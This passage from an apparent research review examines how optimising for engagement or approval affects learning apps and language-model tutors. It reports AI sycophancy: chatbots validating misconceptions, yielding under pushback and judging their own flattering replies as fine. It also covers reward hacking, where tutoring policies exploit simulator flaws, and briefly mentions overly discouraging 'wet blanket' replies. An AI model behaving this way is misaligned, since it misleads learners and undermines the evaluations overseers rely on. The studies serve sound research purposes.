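A drift towards easy items could start in the same way. If learners finish easy lessons more often, those lessons will look better in the system's records. *Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding Over-Practice Steps* (2025) cites studies from the 1970s in which students took part less when they could expect to solve fewer than 80% of problems correctly. But people also choose courses because a degree or job requires them, and those courses may be hard.

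Morsy and Karypis (2019), in *Will this Course Increase or Decrease Your GPA?*, checked for this bias using 16 years of records from the University of Minnesota. Their recommenders learn which courses students tend to take after which others. One version counts every student who took a course next. A second counts only students whose grade in it was at least as high as their previous average, and a third also subtracts those whose grade was lower.

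Suppose 40 students took statistics after an introductory course, and 30 of them did at least as well as usual. Another 25 took film history, and 24 did at least as well as usual. Statistics leads by 40 to 25 counting all students, and by 30 to 24 counting only those who did at least as well as usual. Film history leads by 23 to 20 after subtracting the number of students who did worse than usual from the number who did at least as well.

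| What the recommender counts | Average grade in recommended courses (out of 4) |
|---|---|
| Everyone who took the course next | 3.24 |
| Only students who did at least as well as usual | 3.40 |
| Those students, minus the ones who did worse | 3.56 |

The version that ignored grades recommended courses with lower grades than the average of 3.50 for all courses, which is evidence that recommenders do not automatically favour easy courses. Including grades raised the average for recommended courses by 0.32, roughly the difference between a B+ and an A−. Morsy and Karypis call this preference for easier courses slight and conclude that their methods are not prone to recommending easy courses. Their conclusion is fair relative to the whole catalogue, but less so relative to the version that ignored grades.

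Higher grades can also mean better teaching or better-prepared students. The version with the subtraction recommended 21% of the courses in which students later did worse than usual, compared with 50% for the version that ignored grades. Steering students towards easier courses could help those who are not ready for harder ones. As in the study of online courses, no students followed the recommendations, so there is still no direct evidence that a live learning platform has drifted towards easier material.

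A laboratory experiment came closer to testing the effect on learning. Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner, in *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*, asked people to learn categories of invented aliens. Each alien had six features, such as brightness and curvature, hidden behind boxes that participants clicked to open. A personalization algorithm tracked how likely each person was to open each box, then chose the aliens it predicted would get the most clicks.

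*Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people who learned to sort aliens with a personalization algorithm looked at fewer features than those who saw a random selection. They also made more mistakes when sorting new aliens, and were often confident in their wrong answers. The task was artificial, and the analysis excluded 143 of the 343 people recruited. Courses usually present a subject's important features without waiting for students to click on them, so the effect could be weaker there.

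### A prayer app with three recommenders

*An Outcome-Based Educational Recommender System* (Askarbekuly, Fayzrakhmanov and colleagues, 2025) compared recommenders in NamazApp, a mobile app that teaches beginners the Muslim prayer. The researchers randomly divided about 5,700 learners into three groups for two weeks. One group got a fixed sequence of items chosen by the app's team. Another got recommendations from collaborative filtering, and the third got recommendations from a knowledge-based method that used a map of which items teach which outcomes.

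| Method | Learners | Sessions per learner | Click rate | Mastery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 1,856 | 6.16 | 30.3% | 0.390 |
| Fixed sequence | 1,963 | 5.63 | 30.3% | 0.464 |
| Knowledge-based | 1,932 | 5.02 | 30.1% | 0.421 |

A company that judged the methods by number of sessions would choose collaborative filtering, which had the lowest mastery score. The fixed sequence produced 19% more mastery in 9% fewer sessions. The click rates were too similar to distinguish the methods.

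To measure mastery, the researchers divided the goal of praying correctly into smaller outcomes, such as knowing how to perform ablution, the ritual washing before prayer. A language model matched each outcome to the quizzes and exercises that test it, and the app's team checked the matches. The formula is:

mastery of an outcome = best result on any item that tests it

total mastery = sum of the mastery scores for all outcomes

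Suppose each result runs from 0 to 1. A learner gets 0.4 and later 0.9 on a quiz about ablution and 0.6 on an exercise about it, but never opens the quiz on what makes an ablution invalid. Mastery is 0.9 for the first outcome and 0 for the second, for a total of 0.9.

Askarbekuly and colleagues say that counting the best result is deliberately generous. It rewards repeated guessing, since someone guessing at a four-option question has a 25% chance of being right on one attempt but a 76% chance of being right at least once in five. The score also never falls when a learner forgets. But these weaknesses probably don't explain why collaborative filtering came last, because its learners had the most sessions and so probably the most chances to improve their best results.

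A more serious problem is that a quiz the learner never takes counts as zero. Suppose everyone would score 0.8 on a quiz, but 49% of one group take it and 58% of another. Their averages would be 0.39 and 0.46, almost exactly the scores for collaborative filtering and the fixed sequence, even though both groups know the same amount. The methods may well have led learners to different quizzes, because an expert designing a sequence can place a quiz after each lesson, while nothing in collaborative filtering ensures this. Giving everyone the same test at the end would remove this problem.

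The researchers deliberately left out a pre-test to show that they could measure mastery during normal use. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but the scores include what learners already knew, so they don't show how much anyone learned. The study also had no delayed test.

The differences in mastery may also be due to chance. With groups of this size, the gap between the fixed sequence and collaborative filtering would be significant at the 5% level only if the standard deviation of the scores were below about 1.17, and a few learners who passed many quizzes could push the standard deviation above that. Askarbekuly and colleagues acknowledge that a larger and longer experiment could establish significant differences between the methods. Their result is a reason to test learning separately from sessions, but it is weak evidence that fixed sequences teach better.

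### Personalised stories on Freadom

Freadom, the Indian reading app that also held the reading contest, offers short illustrated stories in English. Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech*, compared collaborative filtering with the usual selection, which editors made for each school grade. The system gave a story 1 point if a child finished it, 0.5 if the child only started it, 0.3 if the child only opened its description and 0 if the child skipped it. It then predicted the score for each child and story:

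predicted score = σ(base + child + story + match)

The function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The "base" term is the same for everyone, "child" reflects how much the child engages with stories in general, and "story" reflects how much children in general engage with that story. "Match" compares the child's tastes with the story's characteristics, both of which the system infers from past use. For any one child, "base" and "child" are the same for every story, so the ranking depends on a story's general appeal and its match with the child's tastes.

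In 2021, the researchers randomly assigned 7,750 users with at least 60 earlier story interactions to either the editors' selection or personalised stories. The experiment lasted two weeks and changed only the app's "Recommended Story" section. In those two weeks, 3,023 of the users opened the app and 525 looked at a story in that section. The averages below include everyone who opened the app, except 40 users with implausible records.

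| Average per user over two weeks | Editors' selection | Personalised | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement score, one section | 0.28 | 0.45 | 60% |
| Stories finished, one section | 0.15 | 0.27 | 78% |
| Engagement score, whole app | 3.79 | 4.32 | 14% |
| Stories finished, whole app | 1.89 | 2.25 | 19% |

The increase across the whole app suggests that children did not simply switch from other sections. It is less certain than the increase in the one section, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 28%. It is also small in absolute terms, at about a third of a story per child, or an estimated two and a half minutes of reading.

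In this trial, collaborative filtering did not push all children towards popular stories. Children who had mostly chosen less popular stories before the trial gained 0.33 points in the section, while the others gained a statistically insignificant 0.04. The editors' selection showed both groups stories of similar popularity, but the personalised selection showed less popular stories to the children who liked them.

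Agrawal and colleagues matched stories to children's tastes instead of their reading levels, and they did not measure reading skill. Most stories include a quiz, but none of the trial's outcomes used the results. The researchers calculated reading time by adding up the app's estimates for the stories each child finished. In the personalised section, the average finished story had an estimated reading time of about 7 minutes in both groups, so the system probably did not raise completions by choosing shorter stories.

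The system could still have chosen stories with simpler language. Suppose 60% of children who start an easy story finish it, but only 20% finish a harder one. The easy story averages 0.8 points per start and the harder one 0.6, so the system will rank the easy one higher unless the child's tastes outweigh the difference. The researchers could check for this by comparing each story's level with the child's grade, as they did for the reading contest.

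A recommender can take difficulty into account without reducing engagement. *Adaptive Learning Material Recommendation in Online Language Education* (2019) tested a reading recommender with and without an assessment of what users could read. The median user read 13 texts with the assessment and 8 without it, though this again measures use rather than learning.

*The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2026) followed the Freadom system through five months of wider use. Only users above an eligibility threshold got personalised stories, so the researchers could compare users just above it with similar users just below. The estimated effects on engagement were 2.5 times those in the trial. Most of the gains came in users' first weeks, and the effect shrank as users ran out of suitable stories. The comparison is most reliable for users close to the threshold,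 and the early gains may not last a school year.

These results show that personalisation increases use, but without a reading test they cannot show that it improves reading. Children could benefit if the extra minutes replaced a video game but lose out if they replaced harder reading. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure what the extra minutes replaced.

A learning app can measure memory directly and also record engagement. *Large-scale randomized experiment reveals machine learning helps people learn and remember* (2020) compared three ways of selecting questions: with an algorithm designed to improve memory, by difficulty, and at random. Learners with the memory-based algorithm were about 51% more likely to return to the app within four to seven days than those with random questions, and their median forgetting rate was 48% lower. Selection by difficulty raised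 returns almost as much, by about 48%, but the median forgetting rate was 40% lower with the memory-based algorithm than with selection by difficulty.

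## Language-model tutors trained on user approval

Unlike a recommender, which chooses among existing lessons, a language-model tutor writes each reply, so training it on user approval can change how it explains an idea, how much of the work it does for the student, and whether it points out a mistake. Companies train most chatbots partly on people's preferences between answers, and many students use these general-purpose chatbots as tutors.

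### How preference training works

A language model first learns to continue text from a huge collection of writing, and then learns from examples of good answers. The next stage is often reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the company trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts them. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

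P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and the curve depends only on the gap between them. Math Garden uses the same curve to predict whether a child will solve an exercise.

The company then adjusts the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the result is:

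new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

The sign ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, and β sets how hard the training pushes for reward.

Suppose a student writes that 0.35 is larger than 0.4 because 35 is larger than 4. Before preference training, the model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the student the other 80%. Raters who see one reply of each kind pick the agreeing one 55% of the time, perhaps because it sounds friendlier. The formula gives a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The table shows how often the model agrees after training, and how often it would agree if raters had picked the agreeing reply 45% of the time instead.

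| Strength of training β | Agrees, if raters pick agreement 55% of the time | Agrees, if they pick it 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |
| 20 | 93% | 0.4% |

A slight preference for agreement can therefore produce a model that nearly always agrees, and the same is true of a slight preference for correction.

Companies can also use a reward model without further training, by having the language model write several answers and showing the user the one the reward model scores highest. In this example, the user sees an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the candidates agrees, which happens 59% of the time with four candidates and 97% of the time with 16. The size of the raters' preference makes no difference, because only the order of the scores determines which answer is shown.

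### When training increases agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out the general condition under which training makes a model agree with a false belief more often. Under weak optimisation, this happens if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than replies that correct the belief. Under stronger optimisation, the highest rewards matter more, so a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can increase agreement even if agreeing replies have a lower average reward.

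The average reward depends on how strongly raters prefer one reply to another, as well as how often. Suppose that for nine in ten corrections, raters pick agreement over the correction 60% of the time. The tenth correction is so clear that they pick agreement only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, yet corrections have the higher average reward, by about 0.09 points. Raters who usually prefer agreement can still train a model to correct people if some of the corrections are very good.

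Training also has less agreement to amplify when the model is already sure of the answer. If the model in the earlier example had agreed with the student only 1% of the time before training, it would agree 7% of the time at a strength of 10, compared with 65% for the model that started at 20%.

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. With more candidates, agreement rose on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher on average and fell on the others, as the theory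 predicts.

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. They did not test this, but a student who clicks thumbs-up on a tutor's answer fills both roles. A student who believes that 0.35 is larger than 0.4 is unlikely to realise that a reply agreeing with them is worse than one that corrects them.

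The paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief, and it derives the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the decimals example, this penalty is 0.2 points, which exactly cancels the raters' preference. The method needs a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the agreement, which is difficult when a reply agrees only by implication. The paper does not test the method, but it cites an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

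### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that gave users' approval more influence over ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which the company considers often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also included better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy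 in check". Based on OpenAI's account, the thumbs signal probably contributed to the sycophancy, but the company doesn't report retraining the model without it, so the account can't show how much.

Before the launch, the updated model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions and released the update. Two days later it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began to restore the previous version.

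The A/B test probably measured approval correctly, but approval was the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to the training, so it could not be an independent check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people tire of, but it would do less for a student who never finds out that an explanation was wrong.

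OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to let some users volunteer for early trials and to hold back models that behave badly even when the A/B tests look good. On Wizwand, a site that tracks benchmarks, the listing *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 14.5 and two versions of its successor, GPT-5, lower, and so better, scores of 5.2 and 4. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* reports that sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones in early tests with real users.

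Anthropic also tests its Claude models for sycophancy. Its 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5 describes a marked improvement over the previous Sonnet model, but a slight increase in "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Users may also object to overcorrection. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on designing chatbots for people's long-term well-being, that users complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it became cold.

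### Tutors under pressure to agree

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) introduces EduFrameTrap, a benchmark that measures whether a tutor will hold to a correction when a student pushes back. General tests of flattery don't show this. The benchmark contains 360 misconceptions, 60 in each of six subjects: mathematics, physics, economics, chemistry, biology and computer science.

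Each test is a short conversation. A simulated student states the misconception, the tutor replies, the student pushes back and the tutor replies again. Only the last reply counts. The student applies one of three kinds of pressure:

- Jargon: the student defends the mistake with ideas from a more advanced setting, such as using the language of relativity in a beginners' mechanics lesson.
- Authority: the student says that their notes, textbook or teacher support the mistaken claim.
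- Feelings: the student asks the tutor not to say that they are wrong.

The student also speaks at one of three confidence levels, which makes nine conversations for each misconception. Kasneci and Kasneci report results for 252 of the misconceptions and two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows how often each tutor gave in.

| Pressure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
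|---|---|---|
| Jargon | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Authority | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Feelings | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| All three | 14.2% | 14.0% |

The two models gave in at almost the same overall rate but had different weaknesses. GPT-5.2 gave in most often to appeals to feelings in economics (29%), and Claude to jargon in chemistry (30%). The student's confidence made little difference to GPT-5.2, but Claude gave in to jargon 27% of the time when the student sounded tentative and only 12 to 14% when the student sounded surer. Fixing one model's worst weakness could therefore do little for the other's.

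These rates depend heavily on who judges the replies. The same two models also acted as judges. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies as sycophantic and 5.3% of Claude's, whereas Claude flagged about 14% of each model's. They disagreed about 530 of the 4,529 replies. Kasneci and Kasneci read all 530 and labelled 520 sycophantic, so about four in five of the failures they report are replies that one of the judges had passed.

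They also checked a random sample of replies on which the judges had agreed, and found that 10 of 98 passes were sycophantic. If the same share of all agreed passes were sycophantic, the overall rate would be about 23% instead of 14%, though the sample is so small that anywhere from 19% to 29% is plausible. A company that used GPT-5.2 to check its tutor would have found nothing wrong. The same failure would be worse in a reward model, because training would favour polite evasions over corrections.

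Language models wrote the benchmark's misconceptions, and the researchers wrote the simulated student's protests from templates, so real students may push back less often or in other ways. Kasneci and Kasneci present the results as a warning about two models, not as an estimate for all tutors.

Students can also sway a model without applying any pressure. *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) tested five OpenAI models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. In some versions the student mentioned an answer, for example by asking whether it was one of the options. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, got 68% right when the student mentioned no answer. Its accuracy rose by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by up to 15 when the student mentioned a wrong one, which is when a student most needs correcting.

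Larger models switched to an answer the student had mentioned less often: GPT-4.1-nano did so in 19% of cases, compared with 6% for the full GPT-4.1 and 4% for the older GPT-4o. Arvin notes that people without a ChatGPT subscription sometimes get answers from smaller models, so the effect could be larger for students who can't pay. But the models had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't work through the question first. Some switching is also reasonable, since a student's guess can be evidence on questions that are hard for the model.

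### What agreement does to the person

The tests by Kasneci and Kasneci and by Arvin measure only what models write. A student might ignore a bad reply, or discover the mistake in class the next day. Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge they don't show that failures on their benchmark cause lasting misconceptions or reduce learning.

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied how a chatbot that validates users' beliefs affects people. They asked 24 undergraduates to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, using a different chatbot for each, with 10 to 15 minutes per program. Both chatbots received a list of the misconceptions that another model had detected in the student's messages. The researchers told one chatbot to validate the student's beliefs. The other had no such instruction and usually corrected the misconceptions.

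Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the more sycophantic one. The 5% was not significantly different from no improvement. Students asked both chatbots similar numbers of misguided questions and relied on both about equally, but with the more sycophantic one they spent more of their time following bad advice.

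These results measure practice performance, because students had help available. Students also rated 12 statements about each program before and after using the chatbot, on a scale from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), which gives evidence closer to learning. Students who started with a wrong belief moved significantly towards the truth with the less sycophantic chatbot but not with the other. However, the number of statements students judged correctly did not differ significantly between the chatbots. The less sycophantic chatbot mainly made students' confidence more accurate. The experiment had only 24 students, so it could easily have missed a difference in the number of correct beliefs, and it had no delayed test.

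Students rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. In interviews, 17 of the 24 did not mention that one chatbot was more agreeable, and some thought their own questions had caused the difference in replies. However, students rated the less sycophantic chatbot higher for offering alternative ideas and said that their program had improved more with it. A company that asked only whether the chatbot was helpful would have had no reason to prefer either version, but it could have identified the better one by asking about alternative ideas.

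A larger experiment suggests that an ordinary chatbot can mislead people without stating anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 adults to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by two". Over three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed them further examples. One version picked examples that fitted the guess, such as 8, 10, 12, while another showed even numbers chosen in advance.

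| Chatbot | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| Examples unrelated to the guess | 29.5% |
| Examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Instructed to praise and validate | 11.8% |
| Examples that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| No special instructions | 5.9% |

The chatbot with no special instructions raised people's confidence about as much as the deliberately sycophantic versions did. Batista and Griffiths show that such chatbots would mislead even a perfectly rational person who took their examples to be random. Suppose a person guesses that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two", when it could also be "any even numbers". Suppose also that one in 20 sets of even numbers goes up by two. If the person takes 8, 10, 12 for a random example, they should raise the odds of their guess twentyfold. But if the chatbot chose the example because it fitted the guess, the example is not evidence for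 either rule.

The participants were solving a five-minute puzzle, not studying a subject, and nobody tested what they remembered. Still, a tutor could do something similar by illustrating a student's mistaken rule with cases in which it happens to work. For example, a student who thinks that longer decimals are larger would correctly say that 0.45 is larger than 0.4.

### Tact and validation

A good argument for gentle correction is that students may give up if a tutor keeps contradicting them. Kasneci and Kasneci raise this objection themselves, citing research in which feedback sometimes harmed performance. They add that a tutor may be right to follow a teacher's notation or framing of a topic even when others exist.

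The puzzle experiment gives the objection some support. Of the people who saw examples unrelated to their guesses, 16% left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming examples. These dropouts do not explain the difference in results, because about 25% of the group that saw unrelated examples would have found the rule even if everyone who left had failed. But in an app that people use voluntarily over several months, the same tendency to leave could matter much more.

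Kasneci and Kasneci reply by distinguishing tact from validation. They count a response as sycophantic only if the tutor endorses the misconception or substantially blurs the correction after the student pushes for agreement, not merely because it is warm, cautious or deferential. For example, a student might think that 0.35 is larger than 0.4 and ask not to be told they are wrong. A tactful tutor could say that many people read decimals this way, then ask the student to write both numbers in hundredths. A tutor that called the idea an interesting way to look at decimals and moved on would be equally kind, but the student would still have the misconception.

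This distinction resolves much of the objection, since a tutor can usually be encouraging and accurate at once. A harder case is a student who can't cope with another correction that day and would benefit from a pause. Postponing the correction would be a useful simplification if the tutor returned to it later, but softening if it never did. A benchmark that scores only the reply immediately after the pressure can't distinguish the two.

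Students also differ in how they respond to tone. In interviews by Bo and colleagues, some said that a friendly chatbot encouraged them to ask questions, while others had come to take an agreeable tone as a sign that the answer might be wrong. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting people choose between a chatbot that carries out requests, one that thinks a problem through with them and a "coach" that challenges them. The coach would have to explain its objections, and the user could overrule it. They propose this for advice on personal matters, where people are entitled to the last word, whereas a student who overrules a tutor in arithmetic may still be wrong.

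### The tool people prefer and the one that teaches most

User approval is a safe training signal if people prefer the tutor that teaches them the most. Batista and Griffiths cite experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which people rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and were more willing to use the chatbot again. Those experiments measured attitudes, not learning. Studies that measure both preference and learning mostly compare different amounts of help, not different degrees of agreement with the user.

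In *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*, Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025) had thirty university students watch three ten-minute lectures, each with a different note-taking tool. One tool wrote structured notes automatically, another offered short summaries for students to build into their own notes, and the third provided only a transcript. Students preferred the automatic notes because they took less effort, but scored lowest with them on a closed-book test straight after the lecture. They scored highest with the summaries, and their scores with the transcript fell in between.

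*Effects of LLM Use and Note-Taking On Reading Comprehension and Memory*, by Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, compared a chatbot with note-taking in a larger trial with a later test, held in English secondary schools. More than 400 pupils at seven schools studied two short history passages and took a test three days later, according to Schools Week's *Note taking is still king but can AI help kids understand context*. Pupils enjoyed using the chatbot, but they remembered and understood more when they took notes, whether or not they also used the chatbot, according to the health site The Doctor Will See You Now.

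Other studies did not find that people learned less from tools they preferred. In *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025), readers preferred tools that did more of the work, including fully automatic summaries, and their comprehension was no lower. *Self-Efficacy and Favorability Shape Learning from Tutoring Systems and Paper Practice* (2026) reports that students learned more from tutoring software than from paper exercises, but how much they liked each format did not by itself predict how much they learned. People who like a tool can therefore learn less, the same or more, and a company can't tell which from the ratings.

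Experts' approval may not predict learning much better than users' approval does. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much 2,383 people improved after an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor or without a tutor. The tests used new questions modelled on the GRE, a US graduate admissions exam. Separately, 51 experienced tutors compared lesson plans and practice problems written by the models, and preferred those from Anthropic's models. Yet some models they ranked low produced gains that the researchers judged equivalent to those from a human tutor.

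The standard for "equivalent" was loose, allowing a difference of up to 4.1 percentage points between an AI tutor and a human one, when AI tutoring as a whole raised scores by only about 6 points more than watching unrelated videos. Some of the tutors that the experts liked less may therefore have taught less. In the mathematics sessions, students of faster tutors sent more messages, those who sent more messages got more practice problems right, and those who got more right gained more on the test. There was no such pattern in the verbal sessions. Students weren't randomly assigned to send more messages, so the extra conversation may not have caused the extra learning. The post-test came directly after the tutoring, so it didn't measure how much students remembered later.

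## Using learning itself as the measure

Approval from users or experts does not reliably identify the tutor that teaches most, so some researchers instead reward tutoring software for how much students learn. Learning still has to be measured by a proxy, either an estimate of what the student knows or a test that stands in for later ability, and an optimiser can exploit errors in either.

### Reinforcement learning for choosing exercises

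Bandit algorithms are a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards which actions to take. They usually judge each choice by its immediate reward, whereas fuller versions also consider how today's exercise affects what the student can do tomorrow. A tutor of this kind has four parts:

- The state is what the student currently knows.
- The action is the next exercise, hint or explanation.
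- The learner model predicts how each action changes the state and how the student will answer.
- The reward scores the result.

The software can't directly observe whether a student has a skill, because students guess and make slips, so it estimates the probability. Suppose it puts the chance that a child can subtract with borrowing at 50%. Children who can do it answer correctly 90% of the time, and those who can't do it guess the right answer 20% of the time. A correct answer raises the estimate to 82%, and a wrong one lowers it to 11%.

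The software uses this estimate to choose the exercise with the highest expected reward. If the reward is a point for every correct answer, that will be an exercise the child has already mastered. Giving the point for every newly mastered skill instead leads the software to choose an exercise the child is likely to learn from.

Researchers have tried using learning itself as the measure since the 1960s. Richard Smallwood tested an early version on students for a dissertation in 1962, and ten years later the psychologist Richard Atkinson used the approach to teach German vocabulary. In Atkinson's learner model, a word could be unlearned, learned temporarily or learned permanently, and the software chose the word most likely to be learned permanently. On a delayed test, students taught this way did 108% better than with words in random order, while students who chose their own words did 53%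 better.

By 2019, researchers had compared such policies with other ways of ordering exercises in at least 36 studies, and in 21 of them a learned policy did better than all the alternatives. This count overstates the benefit, because 17 of the 24 studies that found an advantage for all students or for weaker ones compared the policy only with random order or other weak policies. Results were best for vocabulary and similar facts (11 of 14 studies), where psychologists have good models of memory. No study found that a learned policy clearly beat every alternative at ordering connected material, such as a fractions course, where learning one topic affects how easily a student learns the next.

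### Policies that look good only in simulation

Testing bad policies on real students wastes their time, so researchers often train a policy on students simulated by the learner model. The policy can then exploit any mistake in that model.

A system for teaching Python, which Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, shows how this can happen. Its learner model tracks the gap between a student's current level and the best level the student could reach. The gap starts at 1 and shrinks with each problem:

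new gap = old gap × e^(−τ(1.2 + a))

Here τ is the student's learning speed and a is the problem's difficulty, from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard). If τ is 0.3, an easy problem closes 30% of the gap and a very hard one closes 72%. The formula is the same for beginners, who in reality might learn nothing from a very hard problem. A policy that closed the gap as fast as possible would therefore give everyone very hard problems from the start.

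Chung and colleagues reward the software for following a difficulty schedule, which they set using teaching expertise and data from a pilot study, rather than for closing the gap. The right difficulty starts at 0 and rises by one level when the gap falls to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The software gets 1 point for choosing a problem at the right level and loses 0.25 points for each level of error.

When the researchers trained a standard algorithm in the simulator with this reward, it still chose very hard problems every time. The likely reason, going by the formulas, is that with a τ of 0.3, two very hard problems close 92% of the gap, and from then on very hard problems are the right choice. Always choosing them earns 0.25 points for the first problem, 0.75 for the second and 1 for each of the others, which adds up to 14 of a possible 15 points over 15 problems, leaving aside an extra penalty on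 the first step. The researchers had to penalise hard problems more heavily over the first three steps to stop the algorithm from settling on this policy.

The algorithm used with real students was a different one, which simulates up to ten problems ahead before each choice. In the simulator, it earned 94% of the available reward, compared with 58% for a fixed sequence from easy to hard. These figures measure how closely each method followed the schedule, assuming the learner model was right, rather than how much anyone learned.

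Several policies that looked better in simulation made no difference to real students. Simulating a policy with several learner models is a partial safeguard, because a policy that does well only because of a mistake in one model may do badly in another. Even then, a policy that researchers chose for a fractions tutor did well under several models but no better than the ordinary sequence in an experiment. The students and the order of the problems both differed from those in the earlier data.

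*Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) takes another approach and estimates a policy's results from records of real students. Suppose an app gave a hard exercise to a random 20% of students and an easy one to the rest, then gave everyone a quiz. A new policy would give hard exercises to the 500 strong students and easy ones to the 500 weak students. In the records, 100 strong students got the hard exercise and 70 of them passed the quiz, while 400 weak students got the easy one and 240 passed. Each of the 70 passes counts five times, because only one strong student in five got the hard exercise, and each of the 240 counts 1.25 times. The estimated pass rate is (350 + 300)/1,000, or 65%.

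This estimate needs no theory of how students learn, but it works poorly for long sequences of choices. If an app chooses at random among four difficulty levels, about one student in a billion will receive any particular sequence of 15 choices. The 2026 paper avoids this problem by evaluating each choice separately, so it does not model the whole course of the tutoring.

Recorded data can't correct a reward that measures learning poorly. Mandel, Liu and colleagues, in *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, used recorded data to choose policies for a game and then tested them on 2,000 students. The best policies raised the reward by 32%, but the reward measured achievement within the game, so the experiment doesn't show that players learned more.

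### Rewarding measured progress

A system that rewards observed improvement can rely less on a learner model. The ZPDES algorithm does this with a bandit that favours activities in which the child's success rate is rising. The table shows a simplified version, in which progress is the share of correct answers in the latest four attempts minus the share in the previous four.

| Activity | Earlier four attempts | Latest four attempts | Progress |
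|---|---|---|---|
| Paying in whole euros | 4 right | 4 right | 0 |
| Giving change | 1 right | 3 right | 0.5 |
| Giving change with cents | 0 right | 0 right | 0 |

The algorithm would choose exercises on giving change. A reward for correct answers would instead favour exercises with whole euros, where the child has nothing left to learn. Making exercises easier can raise measured progress only briefly, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

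In *Improved Performances and Motivation in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Clément, Sauzéon and colleagues (2024) tested ZPDES with 265 children aged seven and eight in 11 French primary schools. The children practised arithmetic by paying and giving change on a tablet, in four sessions over two weeks. Some used ZPDES, while others followed a fixed sequence that the researchers had designed with a teaching expert, moving on after getting 75% right over four activities. On a 20-item test, average scores rose from 6.7 to 9.4 with ZPDES and from 6.8 to 8.4 with the fixed sequence.

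Half of the versions also let children choose which objects appeared in the exercises, without changing the difficulty. Children with ZPDES learned more when they had this choice, while those with the fixed sequence learned less. The evidence for this difference is borderline (p = 0.049). If it is real, a feature that makes an app more appealing can help or harm learning depending on how the app selects exercises.

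The children took the final test at the end of the last session, so it didn't measure retention. The reward doesn't measure retention either. It also counts progress that comes from getting used to a new type of exercise, so an algorithm with enough unfamiliar games could keep earning rewards without teaching much arithmetic.

### The Taipei trial

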